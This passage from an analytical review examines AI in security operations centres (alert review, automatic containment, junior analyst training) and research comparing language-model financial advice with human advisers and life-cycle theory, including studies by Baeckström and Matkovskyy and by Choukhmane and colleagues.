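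Others leave the final decision to people. In Sacra's *Avoiding Incorrect Decisions in SOC Automation*, the head of security at a Fortune 500 company describes an agent that marks likely duplicates and false positives, and a person then decides whether to close or escalate each alert. Security Arsenal recommends a system used by the software company Elastic, where the agent drafts a verdict and an analyst confirms or overrides it with one click. One-click review is quick, but an analyst who approves a verdict in seconds probably hasn't checked the evidence, and the phishing trial showed how often people accept a wrong "harmless" verdict.

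Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Among teams using AI in the SOC, 57% still had a person review every verdict, and only 30% let AI carry out even low-risk actions automatically. Vectra AI sells security software, but these figures weaken the industry's claims about autonomy. Organisations seem more willing to let AI decide that nothing is wrong than to let it respond to an attack.

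### Containing an attack without approval

The argument for automatic containment is speed. An attacker who controls one computer can use it to reach others, so if containment waits an hour for approval, an attack that began on one laptop may shut down the whole company. Microsoft describes an attack on the company QNET in which someone used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch a harmful program. Microsoft's software automatically isolated the computer and stopped the attack. This is the vendor's account of its own success, but it shows why a company might not want containment to depend on an analyst being awake.

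The argument against automated blocking is that a wrong block can do as much damage as an attack. Isolating the server that processes payments can stop the whole business, whereas losing an office laptop inconveniences one person. Attackers may also fake signs of an attack so that the automation locks out an organisation's own accounts, according to a SANS Institute paper summarised on daily.dev.

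Whether to act immediately depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on what each mistake would cost. Acting first is better when:

chance of a real attack × harm from waiting > chance of a false alarm × harm from a wrong block

If 80% of alerts are real, acting at once makes sense when waiting during a real attack would do more than a quarter as much harm as a wrong block. That will often be true for a laptop, which someone can reconnect in minutes, and less often for a payment server.

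Microsoft limits automatic containment for the same reason. According to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, Defender's new auto-isolate feature fully isolates only ordinary workstations, while servers and other critical machines get more limited containment. The article advises companies to plan how to undo a wrong isolation before turning the feature on. Microsoft also lets customers exempt particular accounts and devices from automatic containment, but advises against it because attackers could then use them more freely.

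Cyber Security News reports that Microsoft's system acts only when its confidence is above 99.99%. This is a threshold inside the software, not a measured error rate. If that confidence were accurate, acting at once would be right even if a wrong block did thousands of times more harm than waiting. The same article credits Microsoft with a "300% decrease" in the likelihood of successful encryption attacks, but a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%. Figures on how often customers have had to reverse an automatic block would be far more useful, but none seem to be public.

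### How many alerts should people review?

Analysts can't review everything, and Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) argue in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* that they shouldn't try to. In their simulation, three layers of AI-assisted detection together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts who review these flags confirm 90% of the real attacks and, by mistake, 5% of the false alarms. If nobody has time to review a flag, the system responds to it automatically.

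attacks stopped = 0.984 × (share reviewed × 0.90 + share not reviewed)

false alarms acted on = 0.143 × (share reviewed × 0.05 + share not reviewed)

With full review, analysts check every attack the system flags and wrongly dismiss one in ten, so the share of attacks stopped is 0.984 × 0.90, or about 0.885. The last two columns below apply the results to 1,000 events, of which 20 are attacks, the same base rate as in the simulation.

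| Share of flags reviewed | Attacks stopped | False alarms acted on | Attacks stopped per 1,000 events | Wrong responses per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 19.4 | 123 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 19.2 | 107 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 17.7 | 7 |

For every 1,000 events, full review misses fewer than two additional attacks and prevents about 117 wrong responses. Aljumaily and colleagues emphasise the fall in detection, but leaving aside the cost of the analysts' time, full review is the better choice unless a missed attack does more than about 68 times as much harm as a wrong response. If the response is to shut down a server, most companies would probably want the review.

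The result also assumes that the system stops every attack it flags when nobody reviews the flag. In the many SOCs that don't allow automatic responses, an unreviewed alert waits in a queue. There, reviewing 12% of the flags would stop only about 11% of attacks (0.984 × 0.12 × 0.90), while full review would still stop 88.5%. This reverses the result, making full review the better choice with the same analysts and detectors.

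Aljumaily and colleagues' formulas don't support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. The simulation picks alerts for review at random, so every extra review brings the same average benefit and loss, and if one review is worth doing, they all are. Reviewing only some alerts makes sense if analysts start with those that the AI is least sure about and those where a wrong response would be most harmful. The numbers in the simulation are illustrative, so a SOC would need to measure its own analysts' accuracy before using the model to set a review target.

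### Where future experts would learn the job

Entry-level analysts do most of the initial sorting of alerts, and AI is taking over this work fastest. In the forum posts that Nath and colleagues studied, many practitioners expected these jobs to shrink or disappear. One poster predicted that the lowest tier would be gone within five years, while another thought AI might cut staff by 15–20%. A third poster said their company had let go all eight of its entry-level analysts. Older rule-based automation had already taken over nearly all their work, and AI later took over the phishing reports that remained.

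Nath and colleagues argue that supervising AI takes experienced analysts, but that analysts gain experience by doing the work AI now does. Research on how analysts learn gives this concern some support. If newcomers pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside experienced analysts, as Albanese and colleagues describe, a company that stops hiring newcomers will eventually have nobody to pass it on to. The university SOC where Banstola and colleagues worked uses students as entry-level analysts partly to give them this experience.

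But a lot of entry-level work may not teach people much, because analysts probably learn little from closing the same false alarm over and over. Albanese and colleagues link this repetition to burnout, and several forum posters described the job as pressing buttons. If AI did the routine searches, beginners could spend more time on difficult cases. Some of the eSentire analysts also used the chatbot to study subjects such as authentication, and Dropzone AI now offers an AI mentor that guides junior analysts through live investigations.

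Nobody has yet shown which effect is stronger. The evidence for a loss of training consists of forum opinions and reasonable inferences from how people learned the job before AI. Settling the question would take several years of data on hiring and promotion, and tests of how well analysts who trained with AI can spot its mistakes.

In the meantime, a SOC can keep some of the old training by giving junior analysts a sample of alerts to investigate before they see the AI's verdict. They could then compare their reasoning with the AI's and discuss the disagreements with a senior colleague. This would use up some of the time that AI saves, but the SOC needs blind checks of closed alerts anyway to find out what its AI is missing.

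## Portfolio advice: 190 professional advisers and AI models given the same clients

No single portfolio is the right answer for a client, so researchers can't compare AI models with financial advisers on accuracy. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) instead compares the portfolios each group chose for the same clients and how much money those portfolios would have made.

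The November 2025 working paper covers two AI models. The version published in the Journal of Corporate Finance in 2026 covers nine, most of which chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. According to King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), an investor who followed AI advice could have as much as £42,000 less after 20 years for every £100,000 invested. The figure is calculated correctly, but it is based on a decade when shares did very well and bonds lost money, and it doesn't show that the advisers gave better advice.

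### Ten clients and seven portfolios

The 190 advisers worked in private banking in Western Europe and had about 11 years of experience on average. Each read descriptions of ten fictional clients, worth between about £800,000 and £40 million, and recommended one of seven portfolios for each.

| Portfolio | Shares | Bonds | Average annual return over a recent decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 51% | 1.9% |
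| 2 | 30% | 45% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 41% | 39% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 53% | 32% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 65% | 20% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 78% | 7% | 7.5% |
| 7 | 86% | 3% | 8.4% |

The rest of each portfolio is cash, property and alternatives such as hedge funds.

One of the clients is Adam, a 45-year-old hedge fund manager worth about £8 million. He earned £125,000 last year but spends at least £230,000 a year. He has no plans for children and wants to retire at 50 to spend his time on vintage cars.

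The working paper tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, with two prompts each. One prompt began with a real adviser's profile, including age, experience and personal investments, and told the model to ignore any bias this might cause. The other omitted the profile. Each model judged each client 190 times with each prompt, once per adviser.

This tests only judgement, because neither the advisers nor the models could ask Adam why he spends so much or had to explain the portfolio to him. The models also had to use only the client's financial information and reply with just their selection. The advisers had no such restrictions, so they could consider the rest of Adam's life.

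### How cautious the models were

The advisers' average choice was 3.68. In the working paper, both models were more cautious than the advisers with either prompt, by 0.19 to 1.15 steps. The last column shows the proportion of the portfolio that would be in shares at each average.

| | Average choice | Difference from advisers | In shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | 3.68 | – | 49% |
| GPT-4o without adviser profile | 3.50 | −0.19 | 47% |
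| Students | 3.42 | −0.26 | 46% |
| Gemini with adviser profile | 3.02 | −0.67 | 41% |
| GPT-4o with adviser profile | 2.81 | −0.87 | 39% |
| Gemini without adviser profile | 2.53 | −1.15 | 36% |

The prompt affected the advice about as much as the choice of model did. Leaving the adviser's profile out of the prompt brought GPT-4o's advice much closer to the human advisers' but moved Gemini's further away.

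In the published version, the models are no longer all cautious. King's Business School reports that some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers, and that one set-up of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall distribution of choices. It could still have disagreed with them about individual clients, because swapping two clients' portfolios, such as Adam's and a 74-year-old widow's, would leave the model's average and distribution unchanged.

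Other research finds that models differ. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three older models fill in a standard investor questionnaire 100 times each. Given no client details, GPT-4o answered like a moderately aggressive investor, while Gemini and Llama answered like moderate ones. The University of St. Gallen's *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks* reports that a study by researchers in St. Gallen and Munich found that AI advice can make private investors' portfolios riskier. AI advice is therefore not always too cautious.

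Baeckström and Matkovskyy also report that the models' choices varied less than the advisers', and conclude that the models responded less to differences between clients. This may be true, but the overall variation is weak evidence for it, because some of the advisers' variation comes from different advisers disagreeing about the same client.

When advisers rated a client as willing to take risks, the models tended to rate the same client as unwilling. This finding is probably a mistake, though Baeckström and Matkovskyy treat it as a real difference in how the models assess clients. Their paper defines 5 on the rating scale as "a lot more" in one place and "a lot less" in another, so the models may have used the scale in the opposite direction from the advisers. The portfolio choices don't have this problem.

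### How a step in risk becomes £42,000

A small difference in annual return grows over time because each year's return also earns returns in later years:

final amount = starting amount × (1 + annual return)^years

Over 20 years, £100,000 grows to about £219,100 at 4% a year and about £180,600 at 3%. The difference is £38,500, nearly twice the £20,000 that comes from adding up 1% of the original sum for each year.

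Baeckström and Matkovskyy calculated what each portfolio would have earned over the past decade. The advisers' average choice, between portfolios 3 and 4, would have returned 4.27% a year and grown to about £230,700.

The working paper and the published version give different figures for the most cautious AI:

| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Final amount with the advisers' average choice | £230,600 | £230,700 |
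| Final amount with the most cautious AI | £181,900 | £189,100 |
| Shortfall | £48,700 (21%) | £41,600 (18%) |

The working paper multiplied Gemini's gap of 1.15 steps by 1.07 percentage points, the average return per step across all seven portfolios. But the steps at the cautious end are smaller. Gemini's average falls between portfolios 2 and 3, and using their returns gives 3.24% a year and £189,100, exactly the published figure. This suggests that the £42,000 headline figure still comes from Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, a small, low-cost model, and not from any of the newer ones. For GPT-4o without the profile, even the working paper's method gives a shortfall of only £7,900.

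The comparison also leaves out advisers' fees. King's Business School reports that a typical fee of 1% a year would reduce the advisers' result to about £190,300, removing nearly all of their advantage over even the most cautious AI without a fee. Above 1.03%, that AI comes out ahead. But an adviser's fee usually covers more than choosing a portfolio.

### What the estimate assumes

The estimate assumes that one decade's returns will continue for 20 years. In that decade, international shares gained about 12% a year and bonds lost about 0.2%, so any portfolio with more shares was bound to do better. If all shares returned 6% and bonds 4%, with everything else unchanged, the gap between the advisers and the most cautious AI would shrink from about £42,000 to £17,000.

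King's Business School also says that the models' extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, or how much returns swing up and down. In the working paper, one step changes volatility by only about 0.35 percentage points, partly because bonds were almost as volatile as shares in that decade. The calculation also understates the benefit of holding both. The paper's figures match a simple average of each asset's volatility, which is accurate only if shares and bonds always rise and fall together. When they don't, gains in one can offset losses in the other.

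The paper's one-year figures have a more serious flaw. Baeckström and Matkovskyy had no one-year volatility figure for shares, and their results are calculated as if it were zero, which makes the riskiest portfolio look like the steadiest.

A client may care more about a crash than about average volatility. If shares fell by 40% and everything else held its value, the advisers' average portfolio would lose about £20,000 of every £100,000, while the most cautious AI model's would lose £14,000. That difference might matter more to someone who needed the money next year than to someone with a long time to recover.

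### Advisers recommend what they own

The study also found that advisers who held more shares themselves tended to have clients who held more shares. An adviser with 31 percentage points more in shares than average had clients with about five points more, and the pattern was similar for bonds. The advisers seem to be applying their own preferences to their clients, a problem that Baeckström and Matkovskyy call projection.

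The pattern among real clients could also arise because people who like risk choose advisers who like it too. That can't explain the results for the ten fictional clients, since every adviser saw the same ones. With these clients, the effect was limited to the riskiest recommendations. Advisers whose own investments were one standard deviation riskier than average had about 31% higher odds of recommending portfolio 6 or 7, but their own investments made no clear difference to whether they recommended portfolio 2 or 3. So projection is real, but clients choosing like-minded advisers may explain some of the pattern among real clients.

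Baeckström and Matkovskyy also report that older and more experienced advisers project less. That finding is less secure because the analysis of real clients counts each adviser about ten times, once per fictional client, even though the adviser's own holdings and real clients stay the same. Counting them repeatedly makes the results look more certain than they are. The link between advisers' and clients' holdings is strong enough to survive correcting for this, but the effects of age and experience on that link may not be.

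AI can pick up this bias from the prompt. Given an adviser's profile and told to ignore personal bias, Gemini still recommended riskier portfolios when the adviser's own investments were riskier. GPT-4o didn't show this pattern. Removing the profile solved the problem, so a firm that drafts advice with AI can avoid it by leaving out the adviser's details, which is easier than removing a human adviser's own preferences.

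### Who gave the better advice?

We can't answer this from the study, because it treats a higher expected return as better. By that standard, every client should get portfolio 7, which would turn £100,000 into about £498,000 at the past decade's returns. The advisers' average choice would have cost a client £267,000 compared with portfolio 7, far more than the £42,000 the most cautious AI's choice would have cost compared with the advisers'. That doesn't show the advisers were incompetent, because many clients shouldn't have 86% of their money in shares, as they would in portfolio 7.

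A suitable portfolio depends on how much risk a client is willing to take and how much the client can afford to take. Adam is wealthy and has no dependants, so he could survive a large loss. But he spends far more than his salary and plans to stop working in five years, and a market crash could hurt his hedge fund and his investments at once, so good advisers could reasonably recommend different portfolios for him. The study has no independent judgement of which recommendations were acceptable, so it only shows how far the models' recommendations were from the advisers'.

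The advisers' average may also be a poor standard. They recommended an average of 49% in shares for the fictional clients, but reported that their real clients held about 28% in shares and 32% in cash. Even the most cautious AI recommended 36% in shares. The real clients may have different needs or may have rejected riskier advice. But if 36% is far too cautious, so are the portfolios of many of these advisers' real clients.

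The comparison is also harder because the advisers answered in late 2019 and early 2020, more than five years before the researchers tested the models. Interest rates were very low when the advisers answered, which gave them a reason to prefer shares to bonds. The models had learned from later texts, which could include the effects of the pandemic and the sharp fall in bond prices in 2022. Some of the gap may come from these differences, and the only way to find out is to ask advisers and models at the same time.

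### What other comparisons found

Hens and Nordlie ran a similar test in autumn 2023 (*How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, 2024). About 48 bankers at a Swiss bank scored ten clients from 1 (least able to take risk) to 5 (most able). ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard scored the same clients 16 times each over several weeks. For about half of the clients, the chatbots' scores did not differ significantly from the bankers'. For the rest, the chatbots were sometimes more cautious and sometimes less.

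The bankers disagreed with each other more than the chatbots varied between attempts. Bankers gave two of the clients every score from 1 to 5, so the advice those clients got would have depended heavily on which banker they met. An AI model that gives a similar answer each time would remove some of this luck, but it could give the same bad answer to thousands of people.

Hens and Nordlie also measured the cost of a wrong score differently. They assumed that the bankers were right on average and counted both too much and too little risk as a loss. With their assumption that shares earn five percentage points a year more than a safe investment, their formula simplifies to:

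annual loss = 2.5% × (recommended proportion in shares − right proportion)² ÷ right proportion

If the right proportion is 50% and the chatbot recommends 75%, the loss is 2.5% × 0.25² ÷ 0.5, or about 0.31% a year. Because the difference is squared, small errors cost very little. The median loss was 0.11% a year for ChatGPT and 0.12% for Bard, while advice at Swiss private banks costs about 1% a year. But the largest loss, from Bard, would have been 3.12% a year.

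This method gives a much smaller loss for Baeckström and Matkovskyy's clients than the headline £42,000. If the advisers' 49% in shares is right, a portfolio with 36% costs the client about 0.09% a year, or roughly £4,000 on £100,000 over 20 years. The £4,000 is probably too low, because it is based on averages and misses larger errors for individual clients. Even so, most of the £42,000 is the reward for taking extra risk, and much of that reward disappears after adjusting for the client's dislike of risk.

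The chatbots' explanations were weaker than their scores. They relied on general rules, such as young people having a long time to invest, and sometimes missed facts that made a client different from the typical case. Bard also invented details, including a student's willingness to buy cryptocurrency. Hens and Nordlie conclude that chatbots can't replace bankers but could provide a second opinion. That conclusion was reasonable for chatbots from 2023, but it is little evidence of how well current models explain their advice.

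*Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles that varied in risk preference, home country, gender, investment experience and interest in sustainable investing. The study found that the models generally gave suitable advice, and that their portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. Larger models adapted their advice more to the investor. Some models favoured shares from the investor's home country, a common human bias, but the study found no sign of gender discrimination.

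*One Size Fits None* (2026) questions how suitable such advice is. In its tests, models based their recommendations mostly on how much risk clients said they wanted, and largely ignored whether they could afford the losses. A portfolio can match a client's stated preference and still be wrong for them, for example if they have little saved and will soon need the money. Letting the models search the web helped somewhat. Human advisers may not do much better. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they tailor portfolios only to a limited extent.

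Relying on one stated preference is especially risky because people change their answers. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) notes that 41% of households in an American panel answered a question about risk differently two years later. The researchers gave seven models 800 real household profiles and changed only the answer to that question. The models relied on it about as much as on an answer they had been told to trust.

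A warning that the answer might be unreliable created a new problem, because it raised the recommended share allocation for clients who refused to take any risk from 4% to 22%. A follow-up question worked much better. When a client corrected a wrong answer after being asked once, the swing it caused in the recommendation fell from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9. Baeckström and Matkovskyy's experiment gave neither the advisers nor the AI models a chance to ask such a question. Asking it may be one of the most useful things an adviser does, though an AI model can do it too.

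### Should AI draft the advice and a professional override it?

Baeckström and Matkovskyy recommend that AI produce a first draft, which a qualified professional can challenge or override. They hope this will limit the advisers' projection while keeping their ability to respond to a client's circumstances. This might work, but no adviser in the experiment saw an AI's recommendation, so the study provides no direct evidence that it does.

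The result would depend on how much the draft influences the adviser. As a simple model:

final recommendation = weight on draft × draft + (1 − weight on draft) × adviser's own view

Suppose advisers give a draft from the most cautious AI half the weight in their final recommendations. The influence of their own investments then falls by half, as intended, but the average recommendation also moves halfway toward the AI's, from 3.68 to about 3.1. That influence doesn't fall at all if advisers ignore the drafts, and they add nothing if they accept every one. To do better, advisers have to rely on good drafts and reject bad ones, which analysts in the phishing trial often failed to do.

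By the study's own method, an average recommendation of 3.1 gives a return only about 0.5 percentage points higher than the AI draft alone. A client paying 1% a year for the adviser's review would therefore end up with less money than one who took the draft. The review could still be worth paying for if it prevented a serious mistake.

The closest real test is *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), conducted with a large German savings bank that was considering offering investments in personal loans. A machine learning model produced advice, and bankers saw it and had the final say. The researchers gave customers either the AI's advice or the bankers' version and observed how they invested.

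The bankers changed the kind of advice customers received, but on average it was no worse than the AI's. Customers followed the bankers' version more closely, especially for riskier loans, and made more money as a result. They followed it just as closely when the researchers described it as purely human advice. Another experiment suggested that people trusted the advice more because a person was involved, not because they expected it to be better.

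This helps when the advice is good, but it also means that an adviser who approves a bad draft makes the client more likely to act on it. The result may not carry over to portfolio advice, because judging a loan is simpler than planning around someone's entire finances.

A proper test of the recommendation would randomly assign advisers to different ways of working, with the same clients at the same time:

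| Group | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Adviser works alone | Whether AI improves on current practice |
| AI works alone | Whether the adviser improves on the AI |
| AI drafts, adviser can override | Whether the recommended design works |
| Adviser decides, then sees the AI's view and can revise | Whether seeing the draft first does harm |

The test would need a better measure than expected return. Before seeing any recommendations, an independent panel could decide which portfolios are acceptable for each client, considering both the client's willingness and ability to bear losses. Adam might have three acceptable portfolios and another client only one. The main result would be how often, and by how much, each group's recommendations fell outside the acceptable range.

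Researchers should also plant some bad drafts, as Bono did with phishing verdicts, to measure how often advisers catch different kinds of mistake. One draft might put 80% in shares for a client who needs the money in two years, and another might be far too cautious for a young client with a secure income. Recording the advisers' own investments would show whether the draft makes them less likely to project their own preferences onto clients, or whether they use the override to put those preferences back in.

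Participants, including the AI working alone, should be able to ask for missing facts. Otherwise, advisers would get credit for something the AI could also have done. The researchers should also time the advisers, because clients are unlikely to pay lower fees if reviewing a draft takes nearly as long as preparing the advice from scratch.

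## Chatbot advice taken without an adviser

Many people who ask a chatbot about money have no adviser to check its answer. They have to spot mistakes themselves, and they usually know less about finance than the professionals in the earlier experiments.

The best recent figure on how common this is comes from a spring 2026 Gallup poll of Americans. *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* (Revell, 2026) reports that 18% of those who had looked for financial guidance used AI. Fortune's headline, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026), applies roughly this figure to the whole country, but the figure excludes people who hadn't looked for guidance.

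Some estimates are higher. MIT Sloan's press release *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports, based on industry surveys, that more than half of adults in the US and the UK have done so. The researchers whose work the release describes found 48% in their own survey, but they recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and counted anyone who had used AI for financial "advice or information" in the past three months. Differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked probably explain some of the gap between these figures and the lower ones.

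Younger people are more likely to use AI for financial advice. *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports that in the Gallup poll, about a quarter of Gen Z and millennial advice-seekers had used AI, while 14% of Gen Z and 21% of millennials had gone to a professional. About three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise with money, compared with eight in ten for financial advisers. Cost probably explains why people use AI even though they trust it less.

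### Simulating a lifetime of chatbot advice

Nobody can wait 60 years to see how today's chatbot users get on. Researchers at MIT and Stanford simulated it instead. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, worked in five steps:

1. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the next year, and one asked how to invest. After quality checks, 952 people's messages remained.
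2. They created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings. For each year of a simulated life, they picked messages at random from a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own.
3. GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, turned the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of investment: bonds and savings, diversified share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as crypto and gold.
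5. The simulation drew the year's pay changes, job losses and market returns at random, and the person started the next year with the resulting savings.

This continues until the person dies, at 90 at the latest. GPT-5.2 has no memory of earlier years, so each year's advice starts afresh.

The study's main strength is that it uses messages from ordinary people, because researchers tend to write much better prompts. People's descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. In a typical example from Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, someone asks where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards.

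One of the simulated people is 26, takes home $62,223 a year and has $24,380 saved. The messages for that year came from a careful saver who wanted to go out more without giving up their savings. GPT-5.2 recommended keeping three to six months of essential expenses in a savings account, investing 15–25% of pre-tax pay in cheap index funds, and moving $300–600 a month into a separate account for fun.

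| | Start of the year | Added during the year | Start of the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and savings | $17,938 | $5,400 | $23,805 |
| Share funds | $6,442 | $12,445 | $19,505 |
| Total | $24,380 | $17,845 | $43,310 |

The person saves 29% of their take-home pay, which is a lot for someone who asked how to enjoy life more. The translation step seems partly responsible. The $5,400 is exactly twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the fun money GPT-5.2 recommended, so GPT-5 mini appears to have counted this spending money as savings.

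Mistakes like this probably don't explain the main results. When Choukhmane and colleagues skipped the translation and asked GPT-5.2 for the amounts directly, spending and investment over a lifetime looked much the same.

### Better than what most people do now

The researchers judged the advice against life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending over a lifetime when income varies and eventually stops. Under the theory, people should save for bad years, own a broad mix of shares, and hold fewer shares later in life.

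In the survey, one-third of people owned no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but in the simulation nearly everyone owned shares and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. Shares made up about 65% of simulated people's investments on average, and the proportion fell after about age 45. Almost all of these shares were held through diversified funds. Simulated people typically retired with over $1 million.

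GPT-5.2 also raised sensible topics that people had left out. About 84% of its answers discussed keeping cash available, usually in an emergency fund, although only 6% of people had mentioned this. When people worried about inflation or a recession, it recommended saving about four percentage points more of their income.

However, these gains come from following the advice every year for decades. Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated that if the survey respondents followed it once, starting from their actual finances, the proportion who own shares would rise by only 5–10 percentage points. The simulated people also face fewer financial difficulties than real ones because they have no debts, mortgages or unexpected bills, whereas "debt" was one of the most common words in the real messages.

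### Job loss, retirement and rebalancing

GPT-5.2 gave its most worrying advice to simulated people who lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and it recommended that they cut their spending by about half too. In the economists' model, spending barely falls, because people use the savings they built up for this purpose. If the 26-year-old lost their job the next year, halving their spending would mean cutting about $22,000, even though their savings could cover that amount for almost two years.

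GPT-5.2 was also very cautious about spending in retirement. More than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of the person's savings, which means $40,000 a year or less for someone with $1 million. This follows a popular rule of thumb. When researchers gave seven chatbots a retirement question, all seven recommended 4%, according to the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*

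This is a weaker criticism than the one about unemployment. Spending faster is best in the economists' model partly because nobody in it lives past 90 or wants to leave money to their children. Real retirees may have good reasons to spend more slowly. Many human advisers also use the same rule.

The third problem is rebalancing, which means buying and selling to bring a portfolio back to its intended mix. Suppose someone has 60% in shares, and shares rise by 25% while everything else stays flat. Shares now make up 75 ÷ 115, or about 65%, of the portfolio. In the economists' model, the investor would sell some shares to return to 60%. Earlier research suggests real households undo about half of such a change. Following GPT-5.2's advice would typically undo none of it, because the advice covered where to put new savings and left existing investments alone.

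The advice also implies an odd attitude to the future. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, β, which sets how much each later year counts:

value of a plan = satisfaction this year + β × satisfaction next year + β² × satisfaction the year after + …

Most people prefer to have things sooner, so β is normally a little below 1. The value that best fits GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034, which would make satisfaction 30 years from now count about 2.7 times as much as satisfaction this year. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that high savings targets may be useful if people tend to fall short of them. But someone who followed the advice exactly would give up a lot during their working years to save money they might never spend.

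The results were very similar with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, so these habits persisted in one newer generation. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which the researchers have not tested.

### What a better question changes

Choukhmane and colleagues then replaced the public's messages with one they had written. It contained the person's full finances, the assumptions to use for returns, taxes and Social Security, and an instruction for GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in life cycle planning.

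The advice improved in two of the three problem areas, but not in rebalancing. Spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner, and retirees used more of their savings. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Choukhmane and colleagues report that only 8.8% of withdrawals were now at or below 4%. The implied β fell to a more normal 0.99.

Most of the improvement seems to come from telling the model what kind of problem it was solving and what to assume, rather than from supplying facts missing from the public's messages. When the researchers added only the missing financial details to those messages, the response to job loss was nearly the same, and 92% of withdrawals were still at or below 4%.

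People are unlikely to get better advice just by pasting in their bank balance. But a company building a chatbot can improve its advice by writing expert instructions once and adding them to every customer's question.

### Different people get different advice

The researchers also ran the simulation with messages from only one group at a time, keeping everyone's luck with jobs and markets the same.

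| Messages written by | Wealth at age 60, compared with the other group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in shares |
| People with lower financial literacy | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Less in shares |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |

These estimates are imprecise. Based on the standard error in the March version, the gap for women could be from about 1% to 7%. Less wealth also doesn't necessarily mean worse advice, since some people may accept a lower return for a safer portfolio.

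Women might get different advice because they write different messages or because the model treats women differently. To separate these explanations, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the proportion the model recommended holding in diversified shares that year. The baseline is a message written by a man and labelled "I am a man".

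| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 | −0.54 |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the 1.50-point difference comes from what people wrote, and the remaining third comes from the label alone. Men were more likely to mention shares and investment strategies, and women to mention debt and safe savings accounts. Vereckey applies the same split to the wealth gap, as did the March version of the paper, but the July version warns that the experiment doesn't measure how that gap divides. The experiment tests the effect of an explicit label on a single year's advice, while the wealth gap builds up over nearly 40 years without any labels.

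The University of Georgia's researchers also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Small differences like these are hard to interpret because chatbots don't give the same answer every time. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 an identical message five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation), more than four times the full gender difference in the table. A single user is therefore likely to notice the randomness more than the bias, but the bias shifts millions of answers in the same direction.

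### Compared with no adviser, or with a good one?

The simulation compares chatbot advice with what people do now and with economic theory. It's good evidence that the chatbot could help someone with no savings plan and no adviser. No human adviser took part, so it provides no evidence on whether someone with a good adviser should switch. Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared models with advisers, but only on choosing a portfolio.

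The simulation also assumes that people do what the chatbot recommends. Much of an adviser's value may come from getting clients to start saving, or talking them out of selling everything in a crash. The savings bank experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that clients are more likely to follow advice when a person is involved. But clients who change an AI's recommendations don't always improve them. Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence from an AI-powered investment service, where users who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took, though other differences between users may explain this.

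If expert questions improve the advice, asking them may be an adviser's main contribution. The simulation partly supports this idea, but it also suggests that the service shouldn't cost much. For someone who saves the same amount every year from age 22 to 60 and earns 5% a year, an adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce final wealth by about 20%, far more than the 4–6% gaps between groups. A client who only needs help with the questions would do better to pay for an occasional meeting or use a chatbot with good built-in instructions.

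The choice of questions also matters. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, three extra questions about money did much less to make the advice consistent than the single follow-up question about risk, and they helped with only some models. Changing the answer about risk affected the advice most for clients under 40, and younger people are also the most likely to use AI for advice. A good human adviser might notice that a client's answer doesn't fit the rest of the conversation, but a client alone with a chatbot has to notice this themselves unless the chatbot asks about it.

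### Does the chatbot have its facts right?

A sensible plan can still fail if the chatbot gets a tax rule wrong. There doesn't seem to be a broad public test of the newest chatbots on tax or pension questions, so the evidence comes from narrower tests.

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (October 2026) examines questions about Indian investments and taxes that leave out a necessary detail. For example, a client might ask for the return on an index without saying whether to include dividends. A model can then give the correct number for a different question, and the client has no obvious reason to doubt it.

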